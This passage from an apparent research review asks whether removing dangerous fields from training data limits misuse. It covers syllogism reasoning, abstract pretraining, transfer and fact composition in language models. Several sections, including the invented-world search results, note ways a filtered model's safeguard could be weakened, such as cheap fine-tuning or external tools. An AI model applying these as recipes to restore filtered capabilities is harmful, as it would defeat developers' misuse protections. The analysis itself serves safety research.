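Their content effect also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above. A system with no errors scores 100. On the English test of 191 arguments, one mistake produces a content effect of about one point and lowers the score to about 58.

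Kartáč and colleagues criticise the score for this instability. Suppose a system has the same chance *a* of being right on every argument, whatever it is about. With *N* arguments in each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility, its expected content effect is still above zero because of chance:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

With 98% accuracy and about 48 arguments in each group, an unbiased system would be expected to show a content effect of 2.3 points from random errors alone, enough to more than halve its score. Only four entries in the first subtask had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce. Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly, had an effect of 2.1 points, as expected from an unbiased system with a few random errors. Even with 1,000 arguments, one wrong answer would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

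The competition is more useful for comparing methods. Several entrants used a language model to translate each argument into formal notation and a conventional program to judge whether it was valid. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash replace the argument's three terms with the letters A, B and C and rewrite each sentence in a standard form such as "All A are B". A rule-based program then compared the result with a list of valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also used a list, which contained the 24 classically valid forms. Both teams scored 100 on the first subtask.

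Kartáč and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and tested each part of their system on 500 practice problems. They used the model to translate the sentences into logical formulas and did the reasoning with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows by strict rules.

| Who translates and who judges | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judges the original argument | 84.2% | 14.7 points |
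| Qwen3-4B translates the argument, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B translates the argument, and a prover judges the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash judges the original argument | 98.4% | 2.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash translates the argument, and fixed rules judge it | 100% | 0 points |

Gemini took the 191-argument test, so its results are not strictly comparable with Qwen's. But the second row shows that formal notation alone did not help the small model. One likely reason is that the formulas kept the meaningful words. A statement about computers became a formula with "computer" in it, so what the model knew about computers could still influence its answer. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found something similar with Flan-T5-large, which has under a billion weights. When it was trained on logical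 formulas alone instead of ordinary English, its accuracy fell from 90% to 61% and its content effect tripled to 31 points.

Other entrants changed the training data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced real entities, and it reached 96.3% accuracy on the English test. The same model scored 76% in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, though on different problems and without fine-tuning. The result does not show how much of the gain came from the placeholders, since practice on ordinary syllogisms would also have helped.

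*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came first on three of the subtasks with 100% accuracy. The team trained small text classifiers on syllogisms that a program generated from rules, some with real nouns and others with meaningless symbols. They credit the symbols with much of the system's ability to generalise, but their multilingual results give little support for this. Adding symbols corrected two answers out of roughly 190 in one comparison and introduced one extra mistake in another. The large supply of correctly labelled arguments probably mattered more. The system's success shows that a classifier can learn logical form from generated examples, but it is little evidence of general reasoning because these classifiers do only one job.

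### Reasoning about obligations

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models, like people, reason better when a problem concerns permissions and obligations. They wrote problems about what someone must or may do, and problems with the same structure about what is certain or possible. For example, "You must take care of your health" implies that you may do so, just as "It is certain that the climate is changing" implies that it is possible. Each kind of problem came in a version that agreed with common sense, one that contradicted it and one that used made-up words.

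Even the best models were often inconsistent. Some accepted that an obligatory act is permitted but not the equivalent claim that an act which is not permitted is not obligatory. The models showed content effects in problems about obligations and in problems about certainty, and the obligation problems were not reliably easier. Negation often caused more trouble than the difference between valid and invalid arguments.

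Some departures from formal logic in these tests are reasonable. In standard logic, if you must post a letter, it follows that you must post it or burn it. Most people would reject this inference because it sounds as if burning the letter would be acceptable. A model that rejects it is following ordinary usage, which is usually what a user wants.

These results suggest that models do not have quite the same schemas as people. For (A), a dangerous task will therefore not necessarily become easier for a model just because it has the structure of a permission rule. The inconsistencies also show that a model can use a rule correctly in one form and fail to use it in another.

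### Reasoning about a field with its content removed

If reasoning depends on content, a model whose developer has removed a dangerous field from its training data may reason badly about that field even when a user supplies the facts. But if the model can put the problem into abstract form, solve it, and translate the answer back, removing the field would not affect its logic.

In most of the experiments above, the logic conflicts with something the model has learned. A filtered model would have learned little about the missing field, true or false, so tests with nonsense words match its situation more closely. Poddar and colleagues replaced the meaningful terms in 40 syllogisms with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to the original and nonsense versions 99% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-OSS-20B and 76% for Llama 3.1 8B.

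For weak models, the evidence favours the first reading. Their accuracy falls sharply when a conclusion is implausible, their answers often change when nonsense replaces meaningful words, and formal notation can make them worse. Removing a field from the training data might therefore weaken their reasoning about it. But this would offer little protection, because a user can supply the missing ability with an external tool. A theorem prover raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 84% to 96%. This works only for problems that someone can write as a set of formulas, which excludes many practical tasks.

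For strong models, the second reading fits better. They show little or no content effect on syllogisms, they handle invented terms almost as well as real ones, and Gemini 3 Flash can replace an argument's terms with letters without help. A developer should not expect such a model to reason badly about a subject just because the subject is unfamiliar. The main doubt is that these models make almost no mistakes on syllogisms, which leaves little room for a bias to show. Content could still matter in longer problems.

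Translating a problem into abstract form can also fail, and filtering might make this more likely. When Muhamad and colleagues applied their method to other languages without first translating the logical words into English, it sometimes treated the Italian words *pianta* (plant) and *piante* (plants) as different terms, which broke the link between the premises. A filtered model might similarly fail to recognise that two technical names mean the same thing. A user who knows the field could fix this with a short glossary, but a novice might not notice the problem.

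Translating the answer back is trivial in a syllogism, because A becomes "cats" again. Translating it back in a practical task also requires specific facts, such as the safe dose in the tumour problem, which skill with symbols cannot provide.

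## Whether language models trained on abstract data improve at concrete tasks

The syllogism experiments mostly tested models that had already learned from all their training data. A more direct test of (A) is to train a model on material with no facts about the world and see whether it gets better at tasks that do involve facts. Some researchers train a new model briefly on abstract exercises before training it on ordinary text. Others start with a model already trained on ordinary text and train it further on puzzles or invented worlds. Most of them were looking for cheaper training data or stronger reasoning, not safer models, but their results still bear on (A).

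### Brackets before words

A simple program can generate procedural data, such as nested brackets, from formal rules. The sequence ( [ ] ) is correct because each closing bracket matches the most recent one still open, and ( [ ) ] is incorrect. A model that has read "( [" and must predict a closing bracket has to keep track of which brackets are still open and in what order, but it learns nothing about the world.

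Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained new models on brackets and several other exercises. In some, the model had to copy, reverse or sort a list, or remove its duplicates. In another, it tracked a stack, a pile where items are added and removed only at the top. Another used a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes at each step by a fixed rule. The researchers gave each exercise to tiny two-layer networks, then trained those networks on simple test tasks. In the recall task, a network read 30 pairs of symbols and had to supply the partner of a given symbol.

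| First exercise | Recall | Adding numbers written backwards | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 76% | 83% |
| Four kinds of brackets | 98% | 36% | 56% |
| Stack | 55% | 35% | 21% |
| Removing duplicates | 19% | 45% | 94% |
| Cellular automaton | 11% | 91% | 77% |

Training on brackets made recall almost perfect but made the network worse at the other two tasks. Results for backwards addition varied by more than 20 points between runs, so only the largest differences on that task are informative. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, the benefits disappeared, so the networks must have learned from the order of the symbols and not merely from seeing them.

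They then trained larger models on ordinary web text, computer code and mathematics problems, with or without a procedural warm-up. A warm-up of about 2 million tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the ordinary data, improved prediction on all three. With a warm-up, a model needed 55% of the web text, or 67% of the code, to predict as well as a model without one. For mathematics it needed 86%, and the warm-up had to be five times longer.

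In the largest models, which had 1.3 billion weights, the warm-up reduced perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token; a perplexity of 28.8 is like choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens.) In a separate comparison at this size, a warm-up of about 1% of the data let a model match the usual result with 66% of the web text.

To find out where the benefit was stored, Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the warmed-up layers and reset the others to random values. A model's attention layers move information between tokens, while its MLP layers process each token separately. Keeping the attention layers helped most with pure code, while keeping the MLP layers helped most with ordinary language. The MLP result is odd because many researchers think MLP layers store facts, and brackets contain none. The researchers had erased what the models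 learned about individual symbols, so only general ways of processing a sequence could carry over.

These results show that abstract training helps a model learn from later text, but not that it helps with tasks the later text never covered. The gains on practical tests were also small. They were under one percentage point on two tests of common sense, and on one of those the models scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. If a developer has removed a dangerous field from the later text, abstract training that speeds up learning from that text adds little risk in that field.

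### Which exercises help

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested how well models answer multi-hop questions, which require joining several facts in order, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They first trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on the stack exercise, in which a model might read "add A, add B, remove, add C" and have to work out that A and C remain. They then trained the models on billions of tokens of educational web text, and finally on 20,000 practice questions that came with the paragraphs needed to answer them.

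They scored answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Lake Victoria" and the model outputs "Victoria", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

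The stack exercise made up about 1% of the training tokens and raised F1 by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions take two to four steps to answer. The models were no better at predicting ordinary text, and the larger one was slightly worse, so a developer who monitored only prediction error would have missed the improvement.

The models improved consistently only on questions that chain facts together, not on questions that compare two independent facts. Shinnick and colleagues also replaced the stack with a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first. The two exercises look almost identical, but models that practised on the queue did worse than models with no warm-up. The stack exercise helped most before training on the web text, less in the middle of it, and not at all afterwards.

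This transfer from meaningless symbols to questions about the real world counts against (A), but it is narrow. The result also suggests that nobody can tell what a model will learn from abstract data by looking at the data. If swapping a stack for a queue reverses the effect, a developer would have to train a model and test it.

The richness of the abstract data also matters. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on invented logic problems. Its average on real-world tests rose from 49.4% to only about 52% when the problems used simple "if … then" rules, but to 60.1% when they also used richer statements with words like "all" and "some". In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B did better on 11 of 14 reasoning tests when its artificial training problems grew gradually harder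 than when they did not. But nearly all the statistically significant gains were on tests of deductive logic, which is fairly near transfer.

### Practising on invented people

The stack exercise did not help a model that had already learned language, but other abstract training does help at that stage. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four finished models, with 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights, on program-generated problems. One set of problems, PhantomWiki, contains encyclopedia-style articles about small worlds of fictional people, with questions such as "Who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The other sets were arithmetic word problems, questions about family trees, and puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each model trained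 on 10,000 problems from one set.

The researchers then tested the models on five sets of multi-hop questions, drawn mostly from Wikipedia, with 500 questions from each. Every prompt included the paragraphs needed for the answer and some irrelevant ones. All four kinds of training helped. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained most after training on the fictional people, with F1 rising by 56% to 131% depending on the test. These gains are relative to low starting scores, such as 36 on HotpotQA, a test of two-step questions, and 14 on MuSiQue.

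A model can also score higher by learning to present its answers in the required format. To check for this, Kabra and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct formatting only. They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions word for word. The table shows the results for models trained on the invented arithmetic problems.

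| Model | Training | Invented arithmetic | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2% | 36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reward for format only | – | 38 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supervised fine-tuning | 77% | 40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 65% | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 14% | 59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reward for format only | – | 64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 77% | 58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85% | 67 |

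Supervised fine-tuning taught both models the arithmetic but barely helped the smaller one on HotpotQA and slightly hurt the larger one. Reinforcement learning improved both models. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the Qwen3 models' gains must come entirely from learning to join facts, because these models already knew the answer format. Their conclusion seems right for the smaller model. For the larger one, the format reward alone produced five of the roughly eight points gained, and each score is uncertain by about two points. The evidence that arithmetic practice helped the larger model on HotpotQA is therefore weak.

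Other findings support their interpretation better. The models improved on new fictional worlds and on questions with more steps than any in their training. Their written reasoning on real questions also contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although training had rewarded only final answers. Training on real questions from the same source as the test still worked better than training on fictional ones. Keeping a model away from realistic examples of a dangerous task therefore probably reduces its skill at that task, though far from completely.

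### Searching for facts in an invented world

The prompts in that experiment contained every necessary fact, so it tested only half of what a person misusing a model would need. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) instead put the articles about fictional people into a searchable collection and gave the model only a question. The model had to write a search query, read the three documents that came back, and keep searching until it could answer. It was trained on about 55,000 questions with up to seven steps and was rewarded only for its final answer.

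Four models with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights all improved on six tests that involved searching real documents or close copies of them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44 to 64 on HotpotQA and from 16 to 35 on FRAMES, whose questions can take up to 15 steps. The Qwen models learned, without being told to, to search more often when a question had more steps. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to operate the search tool, since one of the other models started with a score of only 4 on one test.

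The researchers also trained models on real questions about Wikipedia. On tests built from the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia, training on real questions gave higher scores than training on fictional ones. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, averaged 56.7 with real questions and 52.2 with fictional ones. On tests built from newer editions, the lead shrank for every model, and both Qwen models did better with fictional questions. Two tests with the same structure, one using real names and the other invented ones, help explain this. Qwen2.5-3B originally scored 8 points higher with the real names, presumably because it had memorized some of the facts. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, while training on fictional ones closed it.

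A model trained on tasks where memory is useless learns to rely on the information it finds. This helps accuracy but complicates the safety proposal, because (B) requires that the model cannot get the missing specifics. Casper and colleagues suspected that general skill might help a model find facts it lacks, and these results support that suspicion. In the tests, however, the relevant documents were already in the collection. The model could not find a dangerous detail that nobody has published, however well it searched.

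Making the invented world more complicated did not always help. When questions included added conditions such as "the friend whose hobby is reading", models learned to paste the whole question into the search box, where the rare hobby brought up the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

The program also produces questions at almost no cost, and the training took at most two days on two high-end Nvidia chips. Someone with a downloaded copy of a filtered model could therefore improve the model's ability to search and combine facts without collecting any dangerous documents.

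### Teaching a model to write the abstraction

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) used school arithmetic problems to teach models to write down the general pattern, which the models in the experiments above had to pick up for themselves. If one child is 12 and another is 2 years older, the system first replaces the numbers with the symbols in0 and in1. The model then reasons in words with these symbols and arrives at in0 + in1. Finally, a conventional equation solver puts the numbers back and calculates 14.

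The models began with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples in this style. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the correct final answer and for how closely their formula matched the expected one:

similarity reward = maximum reward × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer formula)

If the formula has five symbols and the model gets one wrong, it earns 80% of the maximum.

The benefit was largest when problems contained misleading extra information. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 36.5% of these problems after the training, compared with 22.7% when it was only shown eight worked examples. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 76.3% to 82.3%, although it did slightly worse on the original problems. The training also improved results in other subjects, but unevenly. The stronger model rose from 43.7% to 54.8% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but by no more than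 0.6 points in any category of MMLU, which tests knowledge of academic subjects.

When Gao and colleagues had the models write only the formula, without working through the problem in words, accuracy on problems with changed names and numbers fell from 44.6% to 23.1% for the small model and from 90.2% to 69.3% for the large one. This resembles how small models got worse at syllogisms when they had to use formal notation. For the safety proposal, it suggests that models might learn less from very abstract training text than from text that keeps its ordinary wording and omits only the dangerous details, which would be better for usefulness but probably worse for (A).

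### Where the training did not carry over

Several studies found much less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points on subjects covered by the training and fell by an average of 3.2 on other subjects. Models trained on mathematics or programming improved at both, but on average they did not improve on questions about medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

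Released models differ in many ways besides the subject they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points in other areas. The copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-based questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer only to tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. That would favor (A), because many dangerous tasks probably resemble medicine more than algebra.

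But results varied widely around these averages. Outside their training subjects, six of the 18 released models improved, and individual results ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, its score on other subjects rose by a statistically significant 1.4 points. Some of the losses may also have little to do with reasoning. One finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score far higher than that, so the model probably gave answers in a format the scoring program did not recognise.

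In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. The table shows accuracy at the start and end of training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% → 66% | 11% → 20% | 21% → 30% | 2% → 6% |
| Science | 42% → 63% | 10% → 37% | 22% → 26% | 2% → 4% |
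| Logic | 36% → 61% | 8% → 22% | 21% → 98% | 3% → 6% |
| Puzzles | 40% → 58% | 11% → 29% | 20% → 33% | 2% → 29% |

Every kind of training raised mathematics scores by about 20 points, but logic and puzzle scores rose much only when the model was trained on that same kind of problem. Science scores rose moderately after training on mathematics or logic, but stayed below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test, so the model may only have become better at completing an answer.

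Transfer can fail even between similar puzzles. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), none of the small models trained on coloured-grid puzzles scored above 3.5% on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of grid puzzles. High scores on familiar types of puzzle did not reliably predict performance on new ones, and changing only the grid size lowered one model's score by 44 points. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised a base model's score on a mathematics test to 68.4%, close to the 69.0% scored by its developer's instruction-trained version. However, puzzle training had no consistent effect on programming.

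Differences in the starting models explain some of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues began with a base model, which had learned to predict text but had little practice at answering questions, so almost any training was likely to help. The small model that Hu and colleagues trained had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it had less to gain. The tests also differed. Questions about medicine or law depend heavily on facts that practising mathematics does not teach. The Wikipedia questions used by Kabra and colleagues also depend on facts, but the model could read them in the prompt or look them up. The studies suggest that abstract practice helps with concrete tasks when the facts are available and the task uses an operation the model has practised. (A) therefore looks weak for tasks that mainly involve chaining facts together, and stronger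 for tasks that need an unusual operation with no harmless equivalent.

### Imitating solutions and practising

How a model learns also affects what it carries over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and the other learned from its own attempts by reinforcement learning.

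| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 43% | 56% | 58% |
| Planning | 11% | 69% | 65% |
| Programming | 30% | 22% | 41% |
| Healthcare exams | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Following instructions | 69% | 42% | 70% |

Training by imitation transferred to science and planning about as well as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged other abilities. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern across more than 20 released models, and those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Scores on healthcare exams fell by about three points after imitation and rose by about three after reinforcement learning. That gain is small, which roughly fits Hu and colleagues' finding that training on mathematics does little to improve answers to questions that depend on knowledge.

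This is probably because imitation trains a model to reproduce every word of a solution, including its style and incidental details, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model's own better attempts more likely. On mathematics problems, Huan and colleagues found that imitation moved the model's internal activations about twice as far as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning most changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed its use of many irrelevant words.

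Imitation can transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights learned habits of planning, checking and backtracking by imitating solutions to puzzles, and then used them in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made the model better at carrying an approach through but less likely to abandon one that was failing. Combining the two methods, with no mathematics in the training data for either, improved the model's best results on hard mathematics over repeated attempts. For misuse, these best results matter more than average accuracy, because a determined user can keep trying, provided they can recognise a good answer.

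### Skills the model may already have had

Apart from the tiny networks and perhaps the grid-puzzle models, every model in these experiments had been trained on ordinary text, usually in enormous quantities. The results therefore show that abstract practice adds to concrete knowledge, but they cannot show that it would replace that knowledge. Some of the practice may not teach the models anything new. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), practice at games improved a model's algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. Because it still played badly, it is more likely that the training helped it use algebra it already knew than that the games taught it algebra.

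Yang and colleagues similarly suspect that mathematics improved after every kind of training because the base model had already been trained on so much of it, and that logic and puzzles did not because it had been trained on little of either. They did not test this. If they are right, a dangerous field that a developer has filtered out of the training data would be more like the puzzles, and training on abstract data would do little to improve the model's performance in it. This is the most encouraging possibility in these studies for someone who wants to remove dangerous details and keep general reasoning.

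Researchers could settle the question by filtering a harmless field out of a model's training data, giving the model abstract practice, and testing it on that field with and without the facts in the prompt. None of these studies did this, and none measured a dangerous task. Nearly all their tests have short answers that a program can check, unlike a long practical project in which nobody knows the right answer in advance.

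These results also may not hold for larger models. The largest model these researchers trained in a controlled experiment had 14 billion weights, and the smallest models often gained most from abstract practice. A frontier model may gain little because it has already learned from ordinary text how to chain facts and check its work. In that case, keeping procedural data out of its training would not make it safer, since it would have learned the general skill from the harmless documents that make it useful.

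## Whether a model can assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces

(B) holds only if a dangerous task needs specifics that the model lacks and cannot get. Deleting every training document that states a dangerous fact may not ensure this, because a model can learn things that no single document contains.

Suppose one document gives the radiation dose that healthy tissue survives, and another gives the dose that a certain machine delivers each minute. A model that has learned both facts can calculate how long a doctor can safely run the machine, even though no document gives that time. This is composition, because the model combines facts that are each stated somewhere. Now suppose no document gives the safe dose, but thousands of patient records list the dose each patient received and whether the tissue recovered. The model would then have to infer the safe dose from the records. If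 the subject were dangerous, a filter that checks documents one at a time could miss the danger in both cases.

### Learning to join skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition with 25 small functions that each change a string of characters. They gave the functions meaningless names so that a model could not guess what they did. For example, func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts « » marks around every character. The result of using both on "aab" depends on the order:

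func_15(func_16(aab)) = func_15(ab) = «a»«b»

func_16(func_15(aab)) = func_16(«a»«a»«b») = «a»«a»«b»

If func_15 runs first, its marks separate the two a's, and func_16 deletes nothing. A model must therefore have learned what each function does, and it must apply the functions from the inside out, carrying the intermediate string from one step to the next.

The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B all 25 functions one at a time. They then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. Some copies practised on combinations of functions drawn from only part of the 25, and the test used combinations of the remaining functions.

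| Further training | Two functions joined | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions, reinforcement learning | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Pairs, imitation of correct solutions | 15% | under 3% | – |
| Pairs, reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

More practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but did little for accuracy on joined functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs of joined functions taught the model a skill it could also use with other functions and in longer chains. Before this training, in more than half of its failures on three-function problems, the model ignored that the functions were joined. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

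Yuan and colleagues then tried Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 2, for example, it can make 16 as (3 + 5) × 2. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Extra practice on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and practice on joined string functions raised it to 35%, although the model had never practised joining steps in Countdown. A model that had learned to join string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. Llama surely knew how to add and multiply already, so the basic training may have partly served to teach it the puzzle's format.

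This result is worrying for (B) because learning composition on meaningless strings helped the model with another task for which it had only the parts. But the training didn't help when the model lacked those parts, which is reassuring.

Llama might have picked up some of this habit from its original training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided that problem by controlling everything their model learned from. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, they report that reinforcement learning taught it to solve new symbol puzzles that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more attempts. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports the effect in larger models too. Practising on joined pairs of problems instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

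### Why the parts often fail to join

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a kind of composition closer to misuse, in which a model combines a remembered fact with one in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the question might ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model has to recall. All the people were invented. The researchers trained one version of a small model by imitation on recalling facts and reading facts as separate tasks, and another directly on questions that needed both. They then tested both versions on the same set of questions that needed both skills.

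| Imitation training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling and reading separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Joined questions directly | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The separate skills did not combine well by themselves. Training directly on joined questions worked much better, except when a question used a relation, such as "advisor", that the model had never practised. Reinforcement learning on joined questions then produced large gains in the model that had learned both skills separately, but almost none in the model that had trained on joined questions from the start. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalise well.

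A task's form also affects how hard it is to put together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used exercises in which a model updates stored data. Starting from the list [1, 2, 3], it might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from zero. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Repeating one operation was easiest, and switching between insertion and deletion was harder. The hardest tasks split into branches whose results the model later had to merge.

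Training on single operations gave small gains on long sequences of one operation and little or none on mixed sequences. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on branching tasks, although the same models were almost perfect at the individual steps. Training on whole tasks helped much more, but models trained this way still got much worse at branching tasks as the problems grew.

Assembling the pieces is hard partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish 10 steps without a mistake 60% of the time, and 30 steps 21% of the time. Splitting a problem into branches can help when it shortens the chain of steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned Countdown solutions with two balanced halves, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones, such as a −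 (b × (c + d)).

Some studies found almost no composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately, often with over 69% accuracy on each, nearly always failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had first imitated some chains of two algebra problems learned to solve chains of up to five through reinforcement learning. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could solve the individual problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

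*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never produces a complete solution, however well it knows the parts. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some two-function problems before reinforcement learning began. In Qu's experiments, some small models that could do every part reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples showing the parts combined was enough to start them improving.

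If Qu is right, a failure to compose is weak protection in a capable general model. Such a model has joined steps in thousands of harmless tasks, so it will probably succeed at a new combination now and then. More practice examples are also easy to generate, as the experiments with fictional people showed.

Physical tasks may be different. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ATOM-Bench*, trained five robot-control models on human demonstrations of single skills, such as pouring or picking an object by colour, and tested them on new tasks that combined these skills. The best model, Pi0.5, scored about 80% on the component skills, with credit for partial progress, but completed only about 16% of the combined tasks. On the single-arm robot, it fully completed only 46% of the tasks that tested one physical skill. Wu and colleagues estimate that difficulty combining skills caused about three quarters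 of its shortfall on that robot's combined tasks, and weakness in the skills themselves caused the rest. The models had no practice at combining skills, so their results resemble those of the language models trained only on single functions.

### Joining two facts without written reasoning

Models combine separately learned facts much more accurately when they can write down the intermediate steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) trained four models on invented facts in separate documents. For example, one document said that Russ is married to Hay, and another said that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The paper then tested whether the models could say where Russ's spouse was born. Models that could reason step by step usually got such questions right. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, even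 though they recalled each fact perfectly and had been trained to answer immediately on 450 similar sets of facts.

The fixed order of a model's layers cannot explain a complete failure. To answer at once, the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up Hay's birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so the model should sometimes succeed. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order, and the model still failed. They suspect that a model learns "Hay" as an answer in one document and as the subject of a question in another, and does not connect the two. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports that a model seems to need to learn each fact twice to combine facts without writing out its reasoning, but only once if it can write it out.

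Accuracy did rise above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when the model had learned one of them in its original training. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes immediately name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 63 kinds of question like this, it was right about 20% of the time. It could recall the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so it joined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

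When a model joins two facts, the second seems to matter more than the first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models that know both facts join them reliably only when the second step resembles second steps from their training. This would favour (B) slightly, since a model has little practice at using facts from a subject that a developer has filtered out. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question. The prompt contained one person's birth year and the fact that another person was born in the same year, and the models had to work out the second person's birth year.

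Leading models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions about real facts without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

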